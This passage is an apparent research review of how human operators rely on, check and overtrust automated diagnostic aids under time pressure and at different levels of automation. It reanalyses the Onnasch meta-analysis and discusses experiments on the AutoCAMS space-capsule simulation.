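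Time pressure can also come from a queue. In a laboratory experiment on serving customers, Snyder, Keppler and Leider (2026, *Algorithm Reliance*) found that people followed an algorithm's advice more when customers arrived faster and when the algorithm was better. They worked faster than people without an algorithm only when both were true.

Most other experiments on time pressure put a deadline on a single task. They leave out the competing tasks that seem to encourage complacency, and their deadlines may not resemble the pressure that professionals face. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested pathology staff with a countdown, but notes that time pressure in clinics typically comes from the number of cases.

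### When is a check worth its cost?

Let p be the chance that a diagnosis is wrong, L the loss from acting on a wrong diagnosis, and C the cost of checking. Checking pays when

p × L > C.

Suppose, for example, that checking a diagnosis always reveals any error, that 5% of diagnoses are wrong, and that acting on a wrong one is equivalent to losing 600 seconds of the operator's time. The expected loss from skipping the check is 0.05 × 600 = 30 seconds, so a check that takes 20 seconds is worthwhile. If other alarms make each of the operator's seconds twice as valuable, the same check uses time worth 40 of the original seconds, which exceeds the expected loss of 30, and the operator does better to accept the diagnosis without checking.

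An operator who trusts the software too much may skip the check even without time pressure. If they assume that only 2% of diagnoses are wrong, the expected loss seems to them to be 0.02 × 600 = 12, which is less than 20. Correcting their trust would restore the check, but would not help the hurried operator, whose trust is already well calibrated.

Dividing both sides by L gives p > C / L. In the illustration, the operator should check any diagnosis with more than a 3.3% chance of being wrong, and time pressure raises this threshold to 6.7%. A careful operator under time pressure should therefore check fewer diagnoses, choosing the most doubtful. Suppose the software is wrong about 2% of pump faults and 10% of sensor faults. An operator who knows this will check the sensor diagnoses and accept the pump diagnoses, with or without time pressure. An operator who knows only that the average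 error rate is 5% will check every diagnosis when there is time, but under time pressure will stop checking and miss every sensor error.

High stakes counteract urgency by strengthening the case for checking. If L doubles along with C, the comparison becomes 60 against 40, and checking is worthwhile again.

In practice, checks sometimes miss the error. If the operator finds it with probability d, checking is worthwhile when p × d × L > C. Time pressure can lower d because people who are short of time tend to be less thorough. Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues list three common responses in *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*: working faster, concentrating on the information that seems most important, and leaving some of it out. A hurried glance at the tank level might take 10 seconds instead of 20 but catch the error only six times in ten. Its benefit is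 then 18 instead of 30, so the glance is worthwhile normally, when C is 10, but not when urgency doubles C to 20.

### What happens to accuracy, workload and trust?

In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft gave participants either 25 or 12 seconds to choose the best uninhabited vehicle for each mission by accepting or rejecting automated advice. With 12 seconds, participants used the advice less accurately and reported a higher workload. Part of the rise in workload ratings may simply be participants reporting that they had less time, which can't explain the drop in accuracy.

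The experimenters also varied how transparent the automation was. Greater transparency made participants more accurate, and they reported trusting the automation more and finding it more usable. But it did not reduce the harm from time pressure, and participants still did worse with 12 seconds than with 25. Tatasciore and Loft suggest that time pressure affects how people process the additional information. Operators still have to read an explanation, even though it can save them from searching for evidence.

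Their automation recommended an action, so the experiment does not isolate the effects of diagnosis. *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support* (Rieger and Manzey, 2024) comes closer to doing so. Participants searched a simulated medical image for target letters, either alone or with a highly reliable aid. They had to move the mouse over each part of the image to see it, so the experimenters could record how much they searched.

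Under high time pressure, people working without the aid became worse at telling images with a target from images without one, but people with the aid did not. However, participants searched less under time pressure and also when they had the aid, which suggests that they followed its advice without thoroughly checking it. The experimenters did not test whether searching less reduced participants' situational awareness.

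Participants with the aid also did worse than the aid alone would have, with or without time pressure, so they must sometimes have overruled correct advice. Time pressure can therefore reduce checking without making people accept all of the aid's advice, and some may be rejecting good advice on less evidence than they would without time pressure.

### Can rushing people improve their decisions?

People typically underuse diagnostic aids and so do worse than they could, according to *Leaving money on the table* (2025). If so, a push towards accepting the advice could help. Suppose an aid is right 95% of the time and an operator working alone is right 70% of the time. An operator who ignores the aid in 20 of 100 cases, regardless of whether it is right, will get about 90 right. Accepting all its advice would raise the total to 95. With an aid that is right only 60% of the time, accepting all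 its advice would lower the total from 62 to 60.

Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009), in *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, found this pattern in a simulated search for targets with a drone. They varied the time pressure and the reliability of the diagnostic automation that helped participants. People under time pressure were more likely to depend on the automation, which improved overall performance when the automation was highly reliable and harmed it when reliability was low. Rice and colleagues suggest that time pressure could be used to stop people from underusing highly reliable automation.

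Time pressure can improve how people perform with reliable automation, but only under narrow conditions. In *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits*, Tunstall and Rice (2013) describe earlier work by Rice and Keller in which people under time pressure did as well as or better than the reliable automation alone. People with enough time tended to ignore its advice and did worse than it. Tunstall and Rice then varied how hard the search was and found a smaller benefit when targets were easy to find. This makes sense because someone who can easily see the target loses less by overruling the aid.

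Rieger and Manzey (2020), in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, found that time pressure did not improve overall performance in either of two luggage-screening experiments. Participants had 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect each X-ray image, either unaided or with an aid of high or low reliability. Those with the aid mostly did worse than the aid alone. Shortening deadlines to encourage reliance would therefore be a considerable risk for an organisation, and it would also fail whenever the software diagnosed a fault badly.

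When operators must call up an aid themselves, time pressure can also stop them from using it. Boussemart and colleagues had 16 people match missiles to missions, with an automatic planner available on request. In the high-pressure scenario, new orders reversed the priorities with 90 seconds left. This doubled the odds of calling on the planner (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 3.42) but did not significantly change performance. However, several participants said afterwards that they should have used the planner after the new orders but had been under too much pressure to think of it. The best result under high pressure came from someone who trusted the planner, accepted its solution as good enough, and then improved one pair of assignments by hand.

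### Do people rely more, or less selectively?

An operator can rely more on an aid without becoming worse at telling its correct diagnoses from its wrong ones. Suppose that an operator accepts 80% of correct diagnoses and 40% of wrong ones without time pressure. If time pressure raises these figures to 95% and 55%, the operator relies more on the aid, but the gap stays at 40 percentage points. If the figures become 70% and 50% instead, the operator accepts fewer diagnoses overall (provided that most are correct), and the gap halves to 20 points. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to measure acceptance of correct and wrong diagnoses separately.

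*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) gives the clearest evidence that people accept more errors. In the larger experiment, 316 people prescribed medicines to imaginary aliens by applying a set of logical rules. Software recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20%, and a wrong one 20%. Some participants worked with timers on the screen.

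People who saw the recommendation before answering agreed with inferior or wrong recommendations 41% of the time without timers and 59% with them. Their average score barely changed, from 0.77 without timers to 0.74 with them, where 1 meant always choosing the best medicine. People without any recommendation scored 0.66 without timers and 0.51 with them. The software therefore prevented most of the drop in score from time pressure, but people also accepted more of its errors, which the average score alone does not show.

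An earlier experiment by the same team did not find a significant increase. Its 159 participants alternated between blocks with and without timers, and those who had worked with timers kept working quickly after they were removed. Operators may keep hurrying out of habit during quieter periods.

Haduong and Smith's review judges more clearly became less selective about which advice they followed. When the software's advice came with a written explanation, the time limit made people less likely to correct their wrong answers by following good advice, and less likely to keep their right answers when the advice was bad. The limit made much less difference without explanations. People working alone do little better than chance at judging these reviews, so participants had little knowledge of their own to check the advice against.

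Two other experiments found more reliance but no clear loss of selectivity. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025), 129 people viewed pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds and decided whether each pair showed the same person. They then saw the answer of a facial recognition system that was right 92.3% of the time, and could change their decision. They did so on 17.7% of trials after a two-second view and on 14.8% after a ten-second view. Part of this increase was reasonable, because their first decisions were less accurate after a shorter view. When the system was wrong, its advice lowered their accuracy at all three viewing times, but the drop was not detectably larger under time pressure.

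Hua and colleagues also compared how often participants changed their minds with how confident they had been. Participants who were guessing switched to the system's answer on 30% of trials when it was right and 33% when it was wrong. Those who felt certain switched on 6.7% of trials in both cases. Participants relied on the system selectively, based on their own confidence rather than on whether the system was right.

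Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology staff to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with AI predictions. In each round, half the images had a ten-second countdown. The researchers measured how far people moved from their first estimate towards the AI's, from 0 (no movement) to 1 (full adoption). The average rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it. At these averages, someone who first estimated 20% and then saw an AI prediction of 40% would give a final estimate of 29.6% without the countdown and 30.8% with it.

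Wrong predictions overturned correct judgements in 19 of 280 cases both with and without the countdown. The resulting errors averaged about 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made these errors more severe but no more frequent. With so few cases and so much variation among them, the difference in severity could easily be due to chance. Some participants might also have changed their estimates after two weeks even without advice.

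These two experiments found no clear loss of selectivity, but this is weak evidence that none occurred, because the face-matching system made only two errors at each viewing time. Swaroop and colleagues detected an effect partly because their software gave inferior or wrong advice 40% of the time, far more often than most organisations would tolerate.

Whether people see the advice before or after forming their own answer explains some of the disagreement. In the alien experiment, people who answered before seeing the recommendation accepted 36% of inferior or wrong advice without timers and 44% with them, a much smaller increase than among those who saw the recommendation first. Rieger and Manzey's luggage screeners also did better when the advice came second. Time pressure harmed the performance of screeners working alone, but it harmed those with the aid only when the advice came before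 they inspected the image. Swaroop and colleagues cite an experiment by Cao and colleagues in which giving people less time to reconsider their answer after seeing advice usually reduced their reliance on it. People in a hurry seem to stay with the first answer they have, whether it is their own or the aid's.

An automated diagnosis usually appears with the alarm, before the operator has formed a view of the fault. A short deadline then makes the operator more likely to accept the software's answer. Asking operators for their own diagnosis first would weaken that effect but take longer. With timers on the screen, Swaroop's participants needed 55 seconds per puzzle when they answered first and 41 seconds when they saw the recommendation first.

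## Does more automation lower workload at the cost of awareness?

Many researchers expect each increase in automation to reduce both the operator's workload and their awareness of the plant. If they are right, a company deciding how far to automate must choose how much awareness to give up for a lighter workload. The evidence comes mostly from laboratory experiments that compared several degrees of automation of one task, and from a 2014 meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of others).

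### The case for a middle degree

Researchers call operators "out of the loop" when automation has direct control and they only supervise, monitor or approve what it does. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, studied this with a navigation task automated by an expert system, a program that reasons from rules supplied by specialists. When the expert system failed, low awareness was associated with slower decisions. The loss of awareness depended heavily on how much control people had kept. Endsley and Kiris attributed the loss to a shift from active to passive processing, because someone who works out an answer learns more about the situation than someone who receives it.

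That suggests a compromise in which the computer does some of the work and the person stays involved. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, Endsley and Kaber (1999) divided a task into four functions: monitoring the displays, generating options, selecting one, and implementing it. They defined ten levels, from manual control to full automation, by assigning each function to the person, the computer or both.

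*Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail. Thirty university students eliminated coloured boxes that drifted towards the centre of a screen, with a reward for each box eliminated and a penalty for each that got through. They could never eliminate every box, so they needed a strategy. Each student did four ten-minute trials. In two, the automation handed over to manual control three times, for a minute each time. In the other two, the experimenters froze the screen three times to ask SAGAT questions.

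No level of automation was best on every measure. Students dealt with the most boxes when they chose the strategy themselves and the computer helped to carry it out. One such level was batch processing, in which they queued boxes for the computer to eliminate. But they recovered more slowly from a failure after batch processing than after picking boxes one at a time, perhaps because they had been thinking about future boxes rather than current ones. The fewest boxes got through at two higher levels, where the computer generated the options alone or together with the student.

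Comprehension was the only aspect of awareness that differed between levels of automation. It was better at the four levels, including full automation, where the computer selected the option or shared in selecting it. Surprisingly, students understood their tasks' priorities and progress better under full automation than under manual control. Their workload was also lower when the computer selected the option.

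Kaber and Endsley concluded that intermediate levels of automation work best, because they combine the computer's processing with the person's judgement and keep the person involved enough to cope with a failure. Their performance results give this some support, but their awareness results don't. If involvement protects awareness, students who only watched should have understood least, but they didn't. This may be because they had more time to look at the boxes when they didn't have to choose among them, and because everything they needed was on one screen. An expert system's reasoning is harder to follow by watching than this task was.

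These comparisons also rest on little data. If each trial used a single level, only six trials per level measured awareness. The comparisons bear only indirectly on automated diagnosis, because diagnosis is not one of the four functions, and the person and the computer shared the monitoring in the same way at eight of the ten levels.

### How the 2014 meta-analysis worked

Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey looked for a general pattern behind such mixed results. They tested what they call the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder. It predicts that more automation will improve routine performance and lower workload, but will also reduce awareness and make performance suffer more when the automation fails. They suggest that operators lose track of the automated task because they spend the freed attention on other tasks. Wickens, Onnasch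 and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, give the example of software that helps surgeons orient themselves during an operation. The more the software does, the faster and easier the surgery should be when it works, and the worse the consequences should be when it errs.

The meta-analysis covered 18 experiments that compared at least two degrees of automation. Few reported effect sizes, so Onnasch and colleagues ranked the conditions within each experiment from least to most automated, with manual control at zero, and then ranked the same conditions on each outcome. Conditions received different ranks on an outcome only if the difference between them was statistically significant.

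Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree. Let N be the number of pairs of conditions. C is the number of pairs in which the more automated condition ranks higher on the outcome, and D the number in which it ranks lower. A and B are the numbers of pairs that tie on automation and on the outcome. Then

τ = (C − D) / √((N − A) × (N − B)).

The result, τ, ranges from −1, where the outcome falls at every step up in automation, to +1, where it rises at every step. Suppose an experiment compares three degrees of automation. Operators find faults fastest with the highest degree, and the other two don't differ significantly. Operators do better with more automation in two of the three pairs, and the third pair counts as a tie, so τ = 2 / √(3 × 2), or about .82.

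Onnasch and colleagues then averaged tau across experiments, weighting each equally, and tested whether the average differed from zero in the direction they expected. The p-values below are as published. Each is meant to be the chance of an average at least that far from zero, in the expected direction, if there were no trend.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average τ | Published p |
|---|---|---|---|
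| Routine performance | 16 | .51 | .0005 |
| Return-to-manual performance | 9 | −.34 | .031 |
| Secondary-task performance, automation working | 8 | .29 | .042 |
| Subjective workload | 12 | −.24 | .056 |
| Situational awareness | 11 | −.29 | .049 |

All five averages are in the direction the lumberjack effect predicts, and the trend for routine performance is well established. The averages measure how consistent a trend is, not how large, so an average of .51 doesn't mean that operators did 51% better. An experiment too small to detect a real effect scores zero, as does one in which automation made no difference. Because manual control had its own rank, some of the trend may reflect the difference between having automation and having none.

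Onnasch and colleagues also took their results as evidence against the idea that a middle degree of automation is best. In their view, every increase in automation adds some risk, so no degree has only benefits. But Kendall's tau is poorly suited to testing this, because it measures how consistently an outcome rises or falls as automation increases. If awareness were highest at the middle of three degrees and equally poor at the other two, the rise and the fall would cancel out and tau would be zero, as if the degree of automation had no effect.

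### Do workload and awareness fall together?

The published workload result contains an error. The 12 values for subjective workload average −.242 and have a standard deviation of .652, so the test statistic is

t = −.242 / (.652 / √12) = −1.28.

With 11 degrees of freedom, the one-tailed p-value is about .11, not .056. The published table gives the same t and a critical value of −1.363, which corresponds to a lenient 10% threshold, and the result does not meet even that threshold. Since .056 is half of .11, someone probably halved a one-tailed value a second time. The evidence for the awareness result is stronger, but its recalculated p-value is almost exactly .05, and Onnasch and colleagues advise caution about it.

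A second apparent error has the opposite effect. The table gives Endsley and Kaber's 1999 experiment a workload value of +.80, which means workload rose with automation. But their abstract reports lower workload when the computer selected the option, which it did mostly at higher levels of automation. If the sign is wrong, correcting it moves the average to −.38 and the p-value to about .02.

Another value is also in doubt. David Kaber's thesis at Texas Tech, *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*, appears to report the experiment that Kaber and Endsley published in 2004. The table shows workload falling with automation in that experiment (−.60), but according to the thesis, the level of automation had little influence on workload. Workload depended instead on the share of the time that the automation was switched on, which Kaber varied from none to all.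 Counting this experiment as zero and using the corrected sign gives an average of −.33 and a p-value of about .04.

Automation probably lowers workload ratings, although the published figures don't establish it. The secondary tasks give some independent support, since people did better on them with more automation in three of the eight experiments and didn't do significantly worse in any.

The averages for workload and awareness come from partly different experiments, so they can't establish whether operators lose awareness when automation lowers their workload. Eight experiments measured both: those of Endsley and Kiris, Endsley and Kaber, Kaber and colleagues (2000), Kaber and Endsley (2004), Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), Reichenbach and colleagues (2011), Manzey and colleagues (2012), and Li, Wickens and colleagues, who simulated the control of a robotic arm. The table shows the tau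 values that the meta-analysis assigned to them.

| Experiment | Workload | Awareness | As automation rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endsley and Kiris (1995) | 0 | −.84 | Only awareness falls |
| Endsley and Kaber (1999) | +.80 (sign doubtful) | +.60 | Both rise |
| Kaber and colleagues (2000) | −.78 | −.63 | Both fall |
| Kaber and Endsley (2004) | −.60 (doubtful) | +.26 | Workload falls, awareness rises |
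| Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) | 0 | 0 | No trend |
| Reichenbach and colleagues (2011) | 0 | 0 | No trend |
| Manzey and colleagues (2012) | −.91 | −.71 | Both fall |
| Li and colleagues | −1.00 | −1.00 | Both fall |

Only three of the eight experiments show the trade-off. Onnasch and colleagues emphasize that the experiment with the largest fall in workload, Li's, also had the largest fall in awareness and the largest gain in routine performance. They conclude that a designer can design for either workload and routine performance or awareness, but not both. Across all eight experiments, the workload and awareness values correlate at about .70, as expected if there is a trade-off. But much of that correlation depends on the 1999 workload value, whose sign is doubtful. Reversing the sign lowers the correlation to about .18, which is negligible with eight experiments.

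The exceptions show that workload and awareness don't always fall together. In Endsley and Kiris's experiment, people became less aware although their workload didn't detectably change, which is easier to explain by passive processing than by freed attention wandering to other tasks. In the 1999 experiment, if the abstract is right about workload, students had both a lighter load and a better understanding. Transparency may therefore matter a lot in a diagnostic aid, since a display that shows the readings behind the diagnosis saves the operator from searching for them and keeps the evidence visible.

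### Is recommending an action the dangerous step?

Onnasch and colleagues' most influential finding for designers is about the boundary between analysing information and selecting an action. They separately analysed six experiments in which some conditions only helped people assess the situation and others also recommended or took an action. Both sides of the lumberjack effect looked stronger in these experiments. The average tau was .68 for routine performance, compared with .51 across all the experiments, and −.90 for return-to-manual performance, compared with −.34.

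If this is right, software could diagnose a leak beyond valve 12 and leave the choice of response to the operator, avoiding the sharpest loss of awareness. Onnasch and colleagues suggest the generation effect as an explanation. This is the finding that people remember things better when they have produced them themselves. An operator who chooses the response has to think about the state of the plant, and can use that knowledge if the software stops working. Onnasch and colleagues therefore recommend keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever a return to manual control would be a serious concern.

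However, the figure of −.90 comes from only two of the six experiments, because the other four have no return-to-manual result. The two values are −.82 (Manzey and colleagues) and −1.00 (Reichenbach and colleagues). Both experiments come from Manzey's laboratory in Berlin, and Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch worked on both. They also account for much of the overall return-to-manual result. Without them, the average across the remaining seven experiments is −.17 (p ≈ .14).

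The figure for routine performance is more reliable because all six experiments contribute to it. Their values in the published table average .74, slightly more than the .68 that Onnasch and colleagues report.

Awareness doesn't follow the pattern. Three of the six experiments measured it, with values of 0, 0 and −.71. Their average, −.24, is a little weaker than the average for all the experiments. This fits poorly with the proposed explanation that choosing an action protects performance by maintaining awareness. The 1999 experiment fits even less well, because students understood the situation better when the computer chose the action.

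The larger experiment by Griffiths and colleagues gives the boundary some support. Students recovered more slowly from failures under the higher degree of automation than under the lower one, although they resolved about as many of the missed conflicts. The difference is smaller than −.90 would suggest. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of recommendation, because the higher degree of automation both chose the action and carried it out.

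The six experiments compared helping people to assess a situation with helping them to act on it, so they can't show that staying on the diagnosis side of the boundary is safe compared with using no software. Return-to-manual performance is also a narrow test, because in the meta-analysis it means performance after the automation has failed completely. Operators can tell that diagnostic software has stopped working when it goes blank, but if it misdiagnoses a sensor fault as a leak, the screen looks the same as it would for a correct diagnosis.

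### Where trust and wrong diagnoses fit in

Onnasch and colleagues did not include trust among the outcomes they pooled. They mention excessive trust as one reason operators monitor reliable automation too little, but their data can't show whether trust rises with the degree of automation, or whether people trusted the automation most in the experiments with the largest losses of awareness. The meta-analysis also can't show whether an aid that lowers workload does so by making operators trust it more and check it less.

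The results for awareness probably include some effects of trust anyway. Onnasch and colleagues combined direct measures of awareness, such as SAGAT and SART, with indirect measures inferred from behaviour, including commission and omission errors. They reasoned that someone who makes such an error hasn't realised that the automation is wrong.

That is often true, but the same error can have other causes. A plant operator might see that the tank level is steady, suspect the sensor, and shut valve 12 anyway because the software has been right about the last fifty faults. This operator noticed the right evidence but gave it too little weight, which is closer to overtrust than to poor awareness. Another operator might trust the software as much as it deserves but have no time to open the tank-level screen. Both errors would be scored as lost awareness in the meta-analysis.

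Counting errors as a measure of awareness also weakens the lumberjack effect's explanation that operators handle failures badly because they have lost awareness. Testing that explanation requires a measure of awareness that is separate from how well operators handle failures, because otherwise the two will be correlated whatever the cause. SART has the opposite bias, because its score can rise just because the task feels easier, which would hide a real loss of awareness. Combining the two kinds of measure doesn't cancel these biases, and it makes the average of −.29 hard to interpret.

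The experiment with the strongest trade-off may not have measured awareness directly. Li and colleagues describe their aims as measuring performance and perceived workload in routine and abnormal situations, without mentioning awareness. The meta-analysis's awareness value of −1.00 may therefore come from errors rather than from questions about the robotic arm. If so, one of the three experiments in which workload and awareness both fell shows only that people with less to do made more mistakes when the automation was wrong. That would still matter for safety, but training people to check the aid might then help more than redesigning the display to improve their understanding.

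### What later research adds

In 2020, Wickens and colleagues restated the conclusions of the meta-analysis, including that more automation reduces workload. They accepted that it lacked studies of real operators in complex settings, where Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that the lumberjack effect applies.

Later syntheses have mostly addressed different questions. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026) pooled 265 effect sizes from 87 studies published between 2000 and 2024. Of the seven influences it examined, task type was most strongly associated with awareness. This may help explain why experiments on moving boxes, navigation and robotic arms found different effects of automation, and it is a reason not to apply an average across them directly to control rooms. Awareness was also moderately associated with better task performance, so a loss of awareness is a concern, but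 it doesn't imply an equal loss of performance.

Research on cars is also mixed. Some studies found that partial automation left drivers with an unsuitable level of workload, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) carried out a meta-analysis because these findings conflicted.

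In *Divergence in situation awareness and workload* (Endsley, Dixon and colleagues, 2024), people operated unmanned vehicles on an inspection task, and their awareness fell by about 20% as workload rose. This is the reverse of the lumberjack account, in which awareness falls as workload drops. Both can be right, because workload can change for different reasons. An operator dealing with three alarms has less attention for each and will understand each less well, so removing two of them should lower workload and improve awareness. Workload also falls if the operator no longer needs to look at the tank level, but looking at it is how the operator would have learned that the sensor had failed.

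## What did studies in process control find?

Process-control experiments most closely resemble the cooling-loop example. Participants monitor a simulated plant that runs mostly automatically. When an alarm sounds, software names a cause, and participants can open the readings that would confirm or contradict it with a click or two. The simulator logs each click, so researchers can see who checked a diagnosis as well as who followed it.

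### A space capsule with failing valves

Several of these experiments use AutoCAMS, which simulates the life-support system of a remote space capsule. The system regulates oxygen, cabin pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity by itself until a part fails. Nine faults can occur in the oxygen and nitrogen supplies, including a blocked valve, a leaking valve, a valve stuck open and a defective sensor. When a fault occurs, a red alarm comes on and a clock counts the seconds since it began. The operator has to work out the cause and send the matching repair order. The repair takes a minute, during which the operator controls the faulty subsystem by hand. If the order is wrong, the alarm stays red and the operator has to continue the manual control.

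Tank levels, flow rates and history graphs appear only when the operator clicks on them, and each disappears after ten seconds. Two readings are enough to identify the simplest faults, and others take three or four. With the hardest faults, the readings fit two different causes, so the operator also has to intervene in the system and see how it responds.

With no fixed deadline, the time pressure comes from the oxygen level, which can drift out of range during a fault, and from two other jobs. The operator has to record the carbon dioxide reading every minute and click on an icon that appears about twice a minute.

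Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, tested three versions of a diagnostic aid for AutoCAMS. All three displayed the same diagnosis along with the alarm. The first left the rest to the operator. The second also listed the actions to take. The third listed the actions and, once the operator confirmed, carried them out, including the manual control during the repair.

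The participants were 56 engineering students. Fourteen used each version of the aid, and 14 had no aid. After a day of training, they worked through five 40-minute blocks with six faults in each. Everyone worked unaided in the first and last blocks. In the three middle blocks, the aids diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then misdiagnosed a nineteenth. The experimenters had told the students that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable, and warned them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair.

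### Faster repairs and a lighter load

Students with any of the aids identified nearly all of the first 18 faults correctly, compared with about 91% for students without an aid. The aids differed in speed and in how well students kept the oxygen in range.

| What the aid did | Time to identify a fault | Time oxygen was out of range | Students who followed the wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosed | 28.3 s | 142.5 s | 42.9% |
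| Diagnosed and recommended actions | 28.5 s | 137.6 s | 50.0% |
| Diagnosed, recommended and acted | 20.9 s | 103.1 s | 35.7% |

Oxygen control was better with the fullest aid, as expected, because that aid took over the controls. Identification was also faster, which is harder to explain because all three versions gave the same diagnosis at the same moment. Manzey and colleagues conclude that students with the fullest aid spent less time checking. However, they measured checking time from the alarm to the first repair order, which is the same interval as identification time whenever that order is correct. Students with the fullest aid also only had to confirm the repair order, while the others had to find it in a menu and send it, which probably explains some of the difference of seven or eight seconds.

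The logged clicks are better evidence about checking. On average, students with an aid opened 93.5% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis, and this share stayed about the same from block to block. Over time they opened fewer of the readings that were useful but not essential, so they seem to have learned to check efficiently. Checking differed between the aids only for the hardest faults. For these, students with the fullest aid usually looked at the readings but tended to skip the interventions they needed to tell the two possible faults apart.

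Workload ratings on the unweighted NASA-TLX fell during the middle blocks in all four groups, including the one without an aid, so practice explains part of the drop. They fell most with the fullest aid, and rose most when the experimenters took it away. Performance on the secondary tasks partly matched these ratings. Students with the fullest aid immediately became better at recording carbon dioxide on time, those with the other two aids improved gradually, and those without an aid hardly improved. Response times to the icon did not differ. Since the diagnoses were identical, the extra relief from the fullest aid must have come from the work it did after the diagnosis.

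Students who had used the fullest aid also lost some skill at controlling the oxygen. In the final, unaided block, they did slightly worse than they had in the first block, whereas students who had used either of the two lesser aids did considerably better. This difference was barely significant (p ≈ .04) after Manzey and colleagues combined the two lesser-aid groups. No group became worse at diagnosis.

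In the AutoCAMS experiment, students who received recommendations did as well afterwards as those who received only diagnoses. Performance fell when the software also carried out the actions, which looks more like a lack of practice at one manual job than a poorer understanding of the plant. This complicates the advice to stop at diagnosis and leave the choice of action to the operator. The experiment is also one of the two behind the claim by Onnasch and colleagues that the drawbacks of automation get worse at the step from diagnosis to recommendation.

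### The first wrong diagnosis

When the aid misdiagnosed the nineteenth fault, 18 of the 42 students with an aid followed its diagnosis. The fault was not difficult, because 13 of the 14 students without an aid identified it correctly. The rate of following the wrong diagnosis did not differ significantly between the three versions of the aid. However, with 14 students per version, one student changes the rate by seven percentage points, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference in either direction.

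Even so, the aids improved the students' overall record. Over all 19 faults, a student with an aid got about 18.6 right, and a student without one about 17.3. The advantage depends on how often the aid is wrong. Let e be the share of wrong diagnoses, and suppose that students accept every correct diagnosis and follow 43% of the wrong ones. They then identify the right fault in

1 − 0.43 × e

of all cases. Students working alone managed about 0.91, so the aid stops helping when e reaches 0.09 / 0.43, or about 21%. The real threshold is probably higher, because people who often see the aid fail are likely to check it more carefully. The calculation also counts every error equally, and in a real plant one wrong repair could cost more than many slow ones.

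Of the 18 students who missed the aid's error, only seven had failed to check the diagnosis. The other 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. In the earlier blocks, when the aid was right, students who later missed the error had spent about as long on each reading as everyone else. When the readings contradicted the aid, students who caught the error slowed down sharply, while those who missed it continued at their usual pace.

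Manzey and colleagues call this "looking but not seeing". The students kept opening the right displays, as they had been trained to, but had stopped paying attention to what was on them. If that is correct, a log of checks can overstate how well an operator verifies diagnoses.

The timing data also fit another explanation. A student might have noticed the contradiction, quickly decided that the aid was more likely to be right, and moved on at the normal pace. To tell the two explanations apart, the experimenters had to ask students what they had seen.

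### What students had seen, and what they had learned

In the second experiment, 88 engineering students used the fullest aid, and all eventually received a wrong diagnosis. This was the aid's first error for half of them, while the other half had already received one at the start of the session. Within each half, some students received five correct diagnoses before the final error and others received 20.

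The simulation stopped as soon as a student accepted or rejected the final diagnosis. The student then had to state what the aid had proposed, which readings they had opened, and how those readings related to one another. This procedure resembles a SAGAT freeze, and it makes the experiment one of the few in which researchers measured verification, awareness and trust in the same people.

Eleven students followed the wrong diagnosis. Six of them had not opened all the necessary readings. The other five had, but four of them could not correctly report what was on the screen. The fifth knew that the readings contradicted the aid but followed it anyway, and could give no clear reason. Among the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only four had trouble recalling the readings.

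Inattention explains these numbers better than deliberate trust in the aid does, although the numbers are small. Three of the four students with faulty recall said that the nitrogen flow had been normal, as the aid's diagnosis implied, when it had been much lower. They may never have taken in the real value, or they may have seen it and then misremembered it to fit the diagnosis they had just accepted. Either way, their understanding of the situation was based on the diagnosis instead of the evidence, even though a screen had shown the correct reading.

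The early failure affected trust and checking differently. Students rated their trust in the aid on a ten-point scale, in a longer questionnaire that hid the question's purpose. Trust dropped sharply after the early error and was still low after five correct diagnoses. It took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, and even then it stayed below that of students who had seen no failure. A second failure lowered trust less than the first.

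Students who had met an early failure kept checking more for the whole session, even after their trust recovered. They opened 97.4% of the necessary readings on average, compared with 92.0% for the others. Only 2 of 44 (4.5%) followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with 9 of the 44 (about 20%) for whom it was the first. Students were randomly assigned to meet the early failure or not, so the experiment supports a causal claim, but the evidence is not strong because only 11 students followed the final wrong diagnosis. Manzey and colleagues report p < .03 from a chi-squared test, but an exact test on the same counts gives about .05.

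A trust questionnaire given at the end of a long run of correct diagnoses would therefore have missed most of what these students had learned. Opening 5% more of the readings probably doesn't by itself explain a fourfold difference in errors. The students may also have paid closer attention to each reading, though they did not take detectably longer over a diagnosis. Some organisations might want to create this experience by including deliberate failures in training. The experiment can't show how long the habit lasts, because it followed the students for about two hours at most.

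A long run of correct diagnoses did not make students more careless either. Among those who had seen no earlier failure, six of 22 followed the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and three of 22 did so after 20. The difference is not significant, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if complacency built up steadily with each success. The rate of commission errors varies between experiments. Two studies of similar aids that Bahner and colleagues published in 2008 found rates of 21% and 75%, so none of these figures is a reliable estimate of how often operators in general would follow a wrong diagnosis.

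### Confirming an action or vetoing it

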